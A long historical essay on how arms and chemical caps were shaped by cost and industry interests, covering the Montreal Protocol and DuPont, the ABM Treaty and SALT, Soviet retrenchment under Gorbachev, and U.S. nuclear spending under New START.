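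The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, but the goods and services that used them were worth $28 billion a year, and the equipment already installed was worth more than $128 billion.

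DuPont at first fought regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, recount that its spokesmen warned in 1975 that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. But Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays that year, other brands followed, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Most European governments imposed no such ban. American producers lost about a fifth of the world market, were left with idle capacity, and for more than a decade could raise prices no faster than inflation.

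DuPont had already identified some substitutes for CFCs, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and it stopped the research in the early 1980s. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" with CFCs on price. No producer could sell a more expensive gas while its rivals still sold CFCs.

### DuPont changes its position

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, later called the ozone hole. DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence the next year and concluded that growing CFC output would cause significant damage. The company's environmental manager also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced that "it now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs". It called for an international agreement and said substitutes could be on sale in volume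 within about five years if firms had the incentive to make them.

An international cap suited DuPont better than an American one. The aerosol ban had already reduced its share of the world market, and an American cap could have reduced it further. An international cap would also create customers for substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. The substitutes were harder to make, so fewer firms would compete. Manufacturers that used CFCs could bear the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of their products. If a refrigerator costs $500 and contains $2 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price adds $18, or less than 4 per cent.

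While a cap lasts, it can also make the capped product more profitable, much as a cartel's members gain by holding back output. Environmental groups saw this as a danger, and in 1990 Congress imposed a tax to capture some of the windfall from scarcer CFCs.

### The trade measures

The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 agreed to cut production and consumption of the five main CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998. They defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and capped it along with production so that no region would gain a commercial advantage. The limit applied to the five gases together, weighted by how much ozone each destroys, so a country could start with the cheapest cuts. Developing countries that used little of these gases had ten more years to comply.

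The naval caps had no good way to deal with outsiders, as Argentina and Chile discovered when Brazil ordered its dreadnoughts. The Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, each member had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the Protocol's entry into force. Members were later to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, and to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. They also promised to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and to give no new subsidies for building CFC plants there. A non-member could avoid the import bans by meeting the limits and reporting its data.

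These rules matter because CFC makers earned a profit, which makes the net cost k in the repeated game negative. Only the danger d can then satisfy the condition for the cap to last, k + d ≥ (1 − δ)b. With δ = 0.8 as before, a net cost of −1, a danger of 2 and a prize b of 10 for the one country that goes on producing, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the cap fails. If import bans close the members' markets and cut the prize to 4, the right side falls to 0.8 and the cap holds. Each producer also faces less danger than the world as a whole, because most of the damage from its gases falls on other countries.

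According to Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett credits the trade measures with solving the enforcement problem. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but it is difficult to say how many joined because of the threat of trade measures and how many because of the fund that richer countries had set up in 1990 to help poorer ones switch. DuPont had backed the Protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage.

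### Why the limits tightened

In March 1988 an international panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. The German producer Hoechst accepted an eventual end to production that December, and in April 1989 set a deadline of 1995. CFCs brought in only about 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's turnover, and it was moving away from cheap bulk chemicals anyway. Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community to go faster.

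Some customers also found alternatives that the chemical companies had not planned to sell them. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how electronics firms insisted they could not do without the solvent CFC-113, then redesigned their cleaning processes or dropped the cleaning step. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the substitutes the CFC producers offered. Refrigeration firms, which worked closely with those producers, waited for a new gas from them, and the sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose until 1990.

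These changes persuaded governments that deeper cuts were possible, and the Protocol's procedures made such cuts quick to adopt. Once the members agreed to tighten a limit on a listed chemical, the change bound all of them six months later without a new ratification. The naval powers had needed a new conference and treaty each time.

| Developed countries' limits | First agreed | After the 1992 meeting |
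|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | Half of 1986 level by 1998 | End of production by the end of 1995 |
| Halons (used in fire extinguishers) | Freeze from 1993 | End by the end of 1993 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 85% cut by 1995 | End by the end of 1995 |
| Methyl chloroform | Freeze in 1993 | End by the end of 1995 |

The Montreal Protocol allowed small exemptions for essential uses. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), it had ended 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals by 2018.

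### Why the industry agreed

DuPont attributed its decisions to science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this explanation, because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter rules. Falkner adds that the findings did not require any particular policy, and that most CFC users went on defending the original limits. The science probably persuaded DuPont that regulation was coming, and the company could tolerate regulation because of its commercial position.

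Some observers suspected that DuPont changed sides because its patents were expiring. Its officials denied this, but they would probably have denied it even if it were true. Low CFC profits are enough to explain the change.

A more important dispute is whether substitutes were ready before 1987. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. Dugoua tested this by comparing the number of patents that mention any of 14 candidate substitutes with the number on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by 135 per cent under a more cautious method. Firms that had been hiding a breakthrough would have rushed to file as soon as governments signed, but the rise was gradual. DuPont and Allied, the second-largest American producer, did file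 some influential patents within weeks.

Patents can't show how close a product is to sale, but other evidence supports Dugoua. Chemists had known many of the substitute molecules since the 1930s, but firms still had to test them for toxicity, find ways to make them cheaply and adapt equipment to them. In 1988 DuPont's environmental manager told the Los Angeles Times that one promising replacement for a solvent had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

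Barrett has also argued that countries reach agreements like this only when cooperation is cheap, and that the Protocol therefore added little to what they would have done alone. His argument fits the modest 1987 target better than the later ones. Dugoua answers that the first binding cut pushed firms into research, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut.

DuPont hoped to profit from the limits on CFCs but gained less than it had hoped. The electronics industry took away the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall and scheduled an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used of the new gases, because it still did some harm to ozone. Critics still thought the industry had done well. *Du Pont*, a case study of the company, objects that the Protocol let firms go on selling obsolete chemicals in developing countries, CFCs until 2010 and HCFCs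 until 2040.

### Buyers and substitutes

Saving money was not a motive for the Montreal Protocol, because governments spent little on CFCs. The American case for a cap rested mainly on the cancers it would prevent. Governments also could not end production by ceasing to buy, as the naval powers had done with warships in 1922. They had to restrict companies that were selling to willing customers, which was much easier because the largest company expected to earn more from CFC substitutes.

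The shipbuilders had no comparable prospect. They could build cruisers or merchant ships instead of battleships, but cruisers also needed government orders, and the companies thought merchant ships needed a subsidy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that under a limit on AI development, organisations with a stake in frontier AI would work to meet whatever condition relaxed the limit, while others might spend money to keep it in force after AI had become safe to develop.

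Firms that have invested in substitutes can also help preserve a cap when their government loses interest. In 2016 the members of the Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) describes how the United States has since stopped paying into the Protocol's fund and cut back border enforcement, while its environmental agency plans to delay the domestic rules. The US Chamber of Commerce and the main trade association for cooling equipment still support the American law that limits HFCs, and companies worry about losing access to foreign markets. Some companies, however, have sued over how the agency divides the HFC allowances.

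## Missile defence and SALT, 1969 to 2002

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two caps on nuclear forces in Moscow, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers per site, one around its capital and one around a field of its own missiles. In 1974 the two countries agreed to reduce this to one site each. The treaty had no end date. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,360 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads that each missile carried.

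A dispute in the US Senate over missile defence did much to bring about both the ABM Treaty and the SALT limits on missile launchers. The treaty lasted thirty years and spared the two governments most of the cost of a new kind of weapon. The launcher limits saved little, because both sides kept paying for better missiles with more warheads.

### The price of Safeguard

Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, was the first president to seek a limit on missile defences. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his Great Society social programmes, and he wanted to avoid a costly and unpopular race in missile defence. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone, so he needed the Soviets to hold back too.

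Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, estimated in 1966 that a full missile defence would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. He thought the Soviets could overcome it by improving their offensive missiles for about a quarter of the cost. In a speech the next year, he said he opposed a large system because it would not work, not because of its price, then put at $40 billion. The two objections are hard to separate, since a defence that costs four times as much as countering it is a bad purchase even for a rich country.

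In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, rejected McNamara's proposal for a treaty. Johnson, with an election coming and Congress pressing for a defence, approved a small system aimed at China. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would have up to twelve sites. The first two would protect Minuteman missile silos in Montana and North Dakota, and the full system would also defend the population against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. Safeguard's interceptors carried nuclear warheads and lacked precision guidance, according to RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025). Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, puts the expected cost, including operation, at $10.3 billion, or $43.2 billion in 1996 dollars. A study by University of Michigan scientists, which an opponent cited in the Senate, put it at $28 billion.

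### The tied vote of August 1969

Safeguard's opponents doubted that it would work, feared that it would speed up the arms race and wanted the money for other things. In a speech in the Congressional Record, Senator Edmund Muskie weighed it against the country's outmoded public facilities and the needs of the poor. For many people the system also stood for what they disliked about the Vietnam War. The columnist Stewart Alsop called a vote against it "the liberals' way of getting back at the generals for Vietnam".

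On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. The amendment would have failed without his vote, because a tie defeats an amendment, although many writers, including Woolf (2020) in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, credit him with saving the programme.

The amendment would not have saved any money that year, because it let the Pentagon spend the bill's $759 million on research into other missile defences. Half the Senate objected to building Safeguard and to what that would cost later, but only eleven senators had voted earlier that day to cut off its research money as well.

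A year later, opponents tried to strike $322.2 million for additional sites and lost 47 to 52, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The administration's best argument was that it could trade the system away in the talks with Moscow. But the Senate's armed services committee had already refused to fund sites meant to protect the population, which left four of the twelve sites Nixon wanted, all beside missile fields.

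### A cap at the level Congress would pay for

According to Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, Nixon wanted a missile defence to trade for a halt to the Soviet missile build-up. Saving money was not his original aim. The Senate debate showed him how hard it would be to start any new nuclear programme if the talks failed. Cameron traces opposition in the Senate to a revolt, set off by Vietnam, against containing communism by military means. The expense of Safeguard, Nixon's missile defence system, was one complaint among several. By late 1970 Nixon had made little progress on Vietnam or China and needed a success somewhere, so he sped up the arms talks. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on missile defence with limits on offensive launchers.

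After signing the SALT agreements, Nixon told Congress that the arms race was "wasteful and dangerous". In private he shared many of his critics' doubts about the deal, and accepted it because Congress would not pay to match the Soviets. *The Demise of America's First Missile Defense System* (Cameron, Hershberg and Kassenova, 2018) argues that presidents of the period, including Nixon, habitually hid their real views on the arms race behind strategic language. Nixon's speeches are therefore poor evidence that he cared about saving money.

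The Pentagon's behaviour is better evidence of how money influenced the treaty. In the spring of 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, insisted on keeping all twelve sites. After the August vote they expected Congress to pay for only two, and began pressing for a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same level. In the summer of 1970 senators seemed willing to pay for more sites if those sites protected missiles. Laird and Packard then regretted the American offer, which the Soviets had already accepted in principle, and in 1971 the American delegation asked for four American sites and one Soviet site. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, eventually settled for equal numbers.

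Within two years, the same two officials wanted a tight cap when money was short and a loose one when funding seemed to be returning. They wanted the limit Congress had set for the Pentagon to bind the Soviets too, and never wanted to avoid the cost of Safeguard. In Washington, the wish to save money came mainly from senators, who did not negotiate the treaty but decided what the negotiators had to offer.

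### What is known of Soviet motives

Soviet leaders did not at first respond to arguments about cost. Kosygin told reporters in London in 1967 that a missile defence might cost more than offensive missiles, but that its purpose was to save lives. But when the talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet delegation was eager to discuss limits on missile defence. In 1970 it quickly accepted an American proposal for a single site around each capital.

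Woolf suggests that Soviet leaders may have worried about the cost and doubted the technology, and the doubts are easier to document. The Soviets had planned 128 launchers around Moscow but cut this to 64 in 1968, apparently because the system's radars were not good enough. They may also have feared that the Americans would build a better system, as Laird and Packard expected. A general wish to economise seems unlikely, because the Soviet Union was building missile silos at close to its fastest rate in a decade while it negotiated. It also kept its Moscow system, which still operates.

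### One site, closed within months

Safeguard had little support even among those who built it. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) quotes a 1970 report from the Nixon archives of an Army analysis, which found that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. In January 1971 Kissinger admitted that the administration was justifying "a missile defense which won't work". The prime contractor, Bell Laboratories, had told the White House that Safeguard's military contribution would be "very slight", and it wanted no more missile defence contracts. Bell had plenty of other work, so it had less reason to protect its orders than the warship builders of the 1920s, who had paid a lobbyist to do so.

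The North Dakota site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the next day the House of Representatives voted to shut it down. The Army had already planned to close it by July 1976, and Congress brought the date forward to the winter of 1975–76. A House committee reasoned that a single site could do little against new Soviet missiles with several warheads. Spinardi adds that the treaty had ruled out the other reason to keep the site, its use as a first step towards a larger system.

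The United States had by then spent nearly $6 billion of the planned $10.3 billion, so the saving was at most a little over $4 billion, and that assumes Congress would otherwise have paid for every site. The saving would be many times larger if the alternative were the $40 billion system that McNamara opposed, but nobody can know whether Congress would have bought one. A few months after Safeguard closed, Brodie made the treaty his best example of arms control that saves money. The archives support his view that the system did not work well, but they also weaken his example, because Congress might have stopped paying for such a system without any treaty.

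### More warheads on the same launchers

By 1972 American engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, using "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles", or MIRVs. If a country replaces 100 missiles carrying one warhead each with 100 carrying three, it has 200 more warheads and no more launchers. The Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 of these warheads by the time the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. It also went ahead with the MX land-based missile, the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber, all of them new.

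The launcher freeze can't have freed much American money, because the United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 and had no large building programme to cancel. Cameron explains that Nixon backed the new weapons partly to win over conservatives and the Defense Department, and that Laird thought them essential to keep allies' trust in American protection. So although the new weapons are usually described as displaced spending, they were closer to a concession that Nixon made to get the agreement than to a use of its savings. Hamaguchi had made a similar concession in 1930, when the Japanese navy received three-quarters of the money that the London treaty freed.

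Some officials also wanted the race to shift from numbers to technology. Cameron cites the argument that the administration limited numbers, where the Soviets were gaining, and steered the competition into technology, where Americans were stronger. The encyclopedia American Foreign Relations blames the Pentagon and its allies in Congress for resisting limits on any weapon in which the United States had a temporary lead, including MIRVs. The Soviet Union soon deployed MIRVs of its own. In 1985 Schelling complained that negotiators had argued over numbers and neglected accuracy, speed and the number of warheads for each target.

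### A model in which treaties raise spending

In 1981 the economists Brito and Intriligator published a formal model in which each defence bureau chooses between buying existing weapons and paying for research on new ones. In the model, a treaty that limits existing weapons makes research more attractive. They proved two theorems on the conditions under which such a treaty leads to new weapons and to higher military spending. They concluded that these treaties would generally speed up the race to build better weapons, and that total spending might also rise, leaving both countries poorer and less secure.

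A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows what has to be true for spending to rise. Suppose a cap frees a sum F. The legislature takes back a share r of it, and the bureau spends the rest on research. Each dollar of that research later leads the legislature to spend g dollars on building the new weapon. Spending then changes by

−rF + g(1 − r)F,

which is positive when g is greater than r/(1 − r). If the legislature takes back a quarter of the money, as Inoue did for Japanese taxpayers in 1930, spending rises when each research dollar leads to more than 33 cents of new weapons. If it takes back three-quarters, each research dollar has to lead to more than three dollars of weapons. A finance ministry that wants to save money therefore has to claim the freed sum at once. It also helps if the treaty covers the new weapon, because g is then close to zero.

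The ABM Treaty nearly met that last condition. It banned the deployment of new kinds of missile defence as well as old ones, so research on new kinds could not lead to large orders while the treaty lasted. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and research on them led to one order after another.

Mackay (1981), in *Strategic arms limitation treaties and innovations in weapons technology*, called Brito and Intriligator's model "ambitious and provocative" and urged them to develop its political side, since economists had no good account of how presidents, legislators and defence bureaus bargain. The American record is inconclusive. Military spending fell after 1970 as the Vietnam War ended, and according to Woolf it rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986. Neither change followed closely from SALT.

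### Why the ABM Treaty survived Reagan

President Ronald Reagan was willing to spend on missile defence, and in March 1983 he announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on lasers, weapons in space and interceptors that would destroy a warhead by hitting it. By Schwartz's count, the United States spent $51 billion, in 1996 dollars, on missile defence between then and early 1997. The ABM Treaty survived these years, which suggests that it did not rest only on a wish to save money.

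The treaty did not stop Reagan from spending this money. In 1972 Laird, Packard and others who hoped to build a large defence one day had made sure that the ban on new technologies did not cover research. Reagan's officials argued that the text also allowed some tests, which led to a fierce dispute. But none of the new devices was ready to deploy, so the administration never had to choose between the treaty and a working defence. The treaty was still in force when Reagan left office.

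The ABM Treaty had also gained supporters. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons came to value it in the 1980s, because they thought neither side would cut its missiles if the other was building a defence. They joined those who had always regarded missile defence as dangerous and those who were content to hold the Soviets back while American engineers worked. It also helped that the treaty had no end date, whereas the Japanese services had spent years planning for the day the naval treaties would lapse.

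The treaty may also have been easy to keep because there was little to gain from breaking it. If the Soviets could cancel an American defence for a quarter of its cost, the gain b in the repeated game was small, and a treaty was hardly needed to stop anyone from building defences. American behaviour after 1976 fits this explanation, since the United States had no site for the next 26 years although the treaty allowed it one.

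### The withdrawal of 2002

The purpose of missile defence changed after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. By the late 1990s American officials worried about countries such as North Korea and Iran, which might have a few simple missiles. Spinardi argues that missile defence came to look effective mainly because the expected attack had shrunk, although the technology had also improved. A defence that Russia could overwhelm cheaply might still stop a few North Korean missiles. In the game's terms, b had risen, and most of the gain was unrelated to the other party to the cap. Brazil had undone the Argentine-Chilean pact from outside in much the same way.

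Critics also argued that the treaty had failed to prevent a build-up of offensive weapons, as Spring (2000) did in *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The growth in warheads after 1972 supports this claim, but it does not show what would have happened if both sides had also been building defences.

President Bill Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could deploy a limited system, and Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The conservatives who had accepted it as a temporary measure thought it was no longer needed. Russia was probably also less able to deter them, since it was much poorer than the Soviet Union had been and could less easily afford a new arms race.

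Spending on missile defence rose as the treaty ended. Schwartz's total averages a little under $4 billion a year for 1983 to 1996. Congress then raised the budget from about $5 billion for 2001 to nearly $8 billion for 2002, which means that much of the increase came before the treaty ended. ZNetwork's *Missile Defense Fraud Goes Ballistic* cites an Arms Control Association total of more than $250 billion for the Missile Defense Agency's programmes between 1985 and 2023, or over $6 billion a year. The New Republic's *A House of Dynamite Explodes the Missile Defense Myth*, a hostile opinion piece, gives $453 billion since 1983, probably because it counts more programmes. The article also puts the cost of the ground-based system that Bush approved in 2002 at $63 billion, about ten times what the United States had spent on Safeguard, though a dollar bought much more in the 1970s.

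## Soviet retrenchment and the end of the strategic caps, 1985 to 2026

When Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, the Soviet economy was hardly growing and its armed forces took a much larger share of output than America's did. By July 1991 he had signed two nuclear treaties that went further than the launcher freeze of 1972, because both required the two sides to destroy weapons. Historians still argue about the most obvious explanation, a shortage of money, partly because nobody in Moscow or outside could say how much the Soviet Union was spending on its armed forces.

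### How heavy the Soviet burden was

*Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts Soviet defence spending in the mid-1980s at 15 to 17 per cent of GDP. The CIA's estimates at the time were similar. The United States spent about 6 per cent. The published Soviet defence budget, about 20 billion roubles, implied only 2 or 3 per cent. In May 1989 Gorbachev told the new Soviet parliament that the true figure was 77.3 billion roubles, or between 8 and 9 per cent of official output. A year later he spoke of 18 per cent of national income. The Soviet economist Oleg Bogomolov thought the share was 20 to 25 per cent of gross national product.

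The lowest figure was a result of secrecy. The published budget mainly covered pay and upkeep, while ministries bought weapons and paid for research under other headings.

Prices caused more lasting trouble. Soviet planners often set the prices of tanks and missiles well below the value of the materials and labour, so even an honest total in roubles understated what the country gave up. The CIA therefore counted the weapons, estimated what American factories would have charged for many of them, and converted the result into roubles. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet share, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. It had not found many more weapons, but had concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient, and the arsenal therefore more expensive, than it had assumed.

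The estimates also use different measures of output. Soviet "national income" left out most services, so Gorbachev's 18 per cent comes to about 13 per cent of GNP as Western economists measure it. Bogomolov's share is higher partly because he thought the economy was smaller than the CIA believed. But every estimate except the published budget puts the Soviet burden above America's. If military spending was 15 per cent of output, cutting it by a third would have freed 5 per cent of output for other uses, which was more than two years of growth at about 2 per cent a year.

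### Decline or new ideas

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made the best-known case for economic causes in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). They pointed to slowing growth and to the cost of the armed forces and the allies in Eastern Europe. They also argued that the Soviet Union was falling further behind in technology because its rivalry with the West cut it off from the international networks in which Western and Japanese firms increasingly developed and made advanced goods. In their view, Gorbachev's "new thinking" about foreign policy was largely a response to these pressures.

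Some of the most useful evidence concerns officials who did not share Gorbachev's ideas. Yegor Ligachev, a leading conservative in the Politburo, later wrote that the economy could not breathe normally with military spending at 18 per cent of national income. If conservatives also wanted to retrench, a different leader might have done much the same.

In October 1986, before he met President Reagan at Reykjavik, Gorbachev privately told the officials preparing for the meeting that without concessions the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it would lose, because it was already near the limit of its strength. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev took notes. This is better evidence of the budget motive than most of the earlier cases offer, because Gorbachev had less reason to pretend to be thrifty in private. However, he was also trying to persuade reluctant officials.

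The historian Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that the new thinking came from Soviet intellectuals who had been studying the West, and in some cases working with Westerners, since the 1950s and 1960s, well before the economy was in serious trouble. He also doubted that the conservatives would have gone nearly as far as Gorbachev. Many of them wanted a breathing space to modernise the armed forces, and accepted his concessions only because he demanded them as the Party's general secretary.

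The economic explanation does not fit earlier leaders well. Yuri Andropov faced almost the same growth figures as Gorbachev, yet his negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when the first new American missiles reached Europe. Other states, such as North Korea, have sustained very heavy military spending for decades by holding down consumption. Economic decline made existing Soviet policy expensive to continue, but it did not determine what the leadership would give up.

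Morriss's master's thesis, *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899-1987* (1990), compares six possible motives, including propaganda, fear of nuclear war and the threat from China, under each leader from Nicholas II to Gorbachev. He found that the need to move scarce resources to the civilian economy was the most persistent reason for serious negotiation, but that Moscow signed only when it had reached rough military equality. When it was behind, it negotiated but kept building weapons. The pattern started with the Tsar, whose 1898 call for a peace conference dwelt on the cost of armaments. He feared that Russia could not keep up with German rearmament and Austria's better artillery. Morriss wrote before the archives opened and called his conclusions "tentative and conjectural". If he is right, though, the Soviet Union could act on its wish to save in the 1980s because its earlier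 spending had brought it to rough equality.

### The treaties of 1987 and 1991

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

These missiles took only a small part of the Soviet military budget, and the Soviet Union had already paid for most of them. Destroying them and hosting American inspectors also cost money. So the direct saving cannot explain why Gorbachev accepted such lopsided terms. Defenders of the economic explanation can answer that he wanted better relations with the West, which would let him cut the far more expensive conventional forces. The timing supports their argument, since the oil price fell by about half in 1986 and the country lost much of its foreign earnings.

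Other details support the critics. In 1987 Gorbachev agreed that the missile deal would include the SS-23, a new missile that his generals said had a range of only 400 kilometres. The concession saved very little money and infuriated the armed forces. That February he had also stopped insisting that the deal wait for limits on Reagan's missile-defence research. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, credits this change to Soviet scientists who were in regular contact with American colleagues and had advised that Moscow could counter such a defence cheaply. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister, which gave him more political freedom.

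Gorbachev also had a security motive for signing the INF Treaty, which removed American Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that he wanted to save money on the weapons he gave up. It is better evidence that he wanted a calmer relationship with the United States so that he could spend less on other weapons.

The larger savings came without any treaty. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and 10,000 tanks, whatever the West did. The following month he said that the defence budget would fall by 14.2 per cent and weapons production by 19.5 per cent. According to American estimates, Soviet military spending had been rising until then. His first nuclear treaty therefore came before the spending cuts, the reverse of the order in the United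 States after 1918.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, followed on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, under rules that undercounted those on bombers, and to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Each side then had more than 10,000 warheads. The Soviet economy was collapsing by 1991, but that can't explain the limits, because Reagan and Gorbachev had settled on both numbers at Reykjavik in 1986, when the economy was stagnant but still working. The collapse may explain why Gorbachev was in a hurry to finish the treaty, and why in 1989 he stopped trying to tie it to missile defence.

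START I entered into force only in December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved. By then Russia could not afford to destroy its weapons on schedule, and the United States was helping to pay for the work. Poverty weakened Russia's ability to enforce the cap, but the United States still found Russian compliance worth paying for.

### The savings Americans expected

As the Soviet threat faded, Americans began to talk of a "peace dividend". William Kaufmann, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution who had advised several defence secretaries, estimated in 1990 that the United States could nearly halve its defence budget by 2000. President George H. W. Bush was more cautious. In January 1992 he stopped production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft, cancelled a small land-based missile and ended purchases of the larger MX. He said the cuts would save another $50 billion over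 five years.

The United States spent about $299 billion on defence in 1990 and $294 billion in 2000. Prices rose by a little over a fifth over the decade, so real spending fell by about a fifth, less than half of what Kaufmann thought possible. Defence spending fell further as a share of GDP, from just over 5 per cent to about 3, because the economy grew. The government kept enough forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, which Kaufmann's deeper cuts would have made difficult. After the attacks of September 2001 the budget rose again.

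Very little of this saving came from the nuclear treaties. Bush chose to make his cancellations, which START I did not require. They also postponed some of the spending. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) reports that for several decades the United States developed and fielded no new nuclear weapons and extended the lives of the old ones instead. Essentially all of its submarines, missiles and bombers now need refurbishing or replacing within two decades. The naval holiday of 1922 had a similar result, because the old battleships wore out while no one was building new ones.

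The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, publishes a new ten-year estimate every two years.

| Published | Period covered | Ten-year cost ($ billion) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | 400 | 40 |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | 494 | 49 |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | 634 | 63 |
| 2023 | 2023–2032 | 756 | 76 |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | 946 | 95 |

The 2019 and 2023 figures, and the changes from the 2017 and 2021 totals, come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* and *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032*. None of the totals are adjusted for inflation, and each period starts two years later than the one before, so some of the increase would have occurred without any change in plans. In the latest estimate, however, planned budgets for the eight years it shares with the previous one are $93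 billion higher. Of the $946 billion total, $357 billion is for running the forces and $309 billion is for new delivery systems and their warheads. The rest is for laboratories, command and warning systems, and a $129 billion allowance for overruns.

That allowance is probably too small. Landay reported for Reuters that the total leaves out an 81 per cent overrun on Sentinel, the planned land-based missile. According to the Congressional Budget Office, nuclear forces' share of defence funding rose from 3.9 per cent in 2014 to 7.4 per cent in 2025, and will reach 9.1 per cent in 2031.

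### New START after the shortage

All of those estimates were made while a cap was in force. New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. American costs more than doubled under the treaty because the United States was replacing the weapons it was allowed to keep. Obama had also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear laboratories and factories while seeking Republican votes for ratification. Nixon and Hamaguchi had made similar promises to get their own agreements approved.

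Russia's part in the treaty tests whether a cap can outlast a shortage of money. In 2000 the Russian economy was worth about $260 billion at market exchange rates, and the government was still struggling with its debts. Oil prices then rose, and by 2010 the economy was worth about $1.5 trillion. Russia signed the treaty even though it had more money and was preparing to spend some 20 trillion roubles on new weapons by 2020. If it had accepted nuclear limits in the 1990s only because it was poor, it should have lost interest in them by 2010.

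In 2010 Russia's arsenal was still shaped by its poverty in the 1990s, and its Soviet-era missiles were wearing out faster than it could replace them. When New START took effect in February 2011, Russia had 521 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the ceiling of 700, and 1,537 warheads, just below the ceiling of 1,550. The United States was above both ceilings, with 882 missiles and bombers and 1,800 warheads. The treaty therefore required the United States to make cuts but required hardly any from Russia, which got a lower American total without having to pay to match the higher one. Japan's navy minister had accepted a ratio in 1922 for much the same reason.

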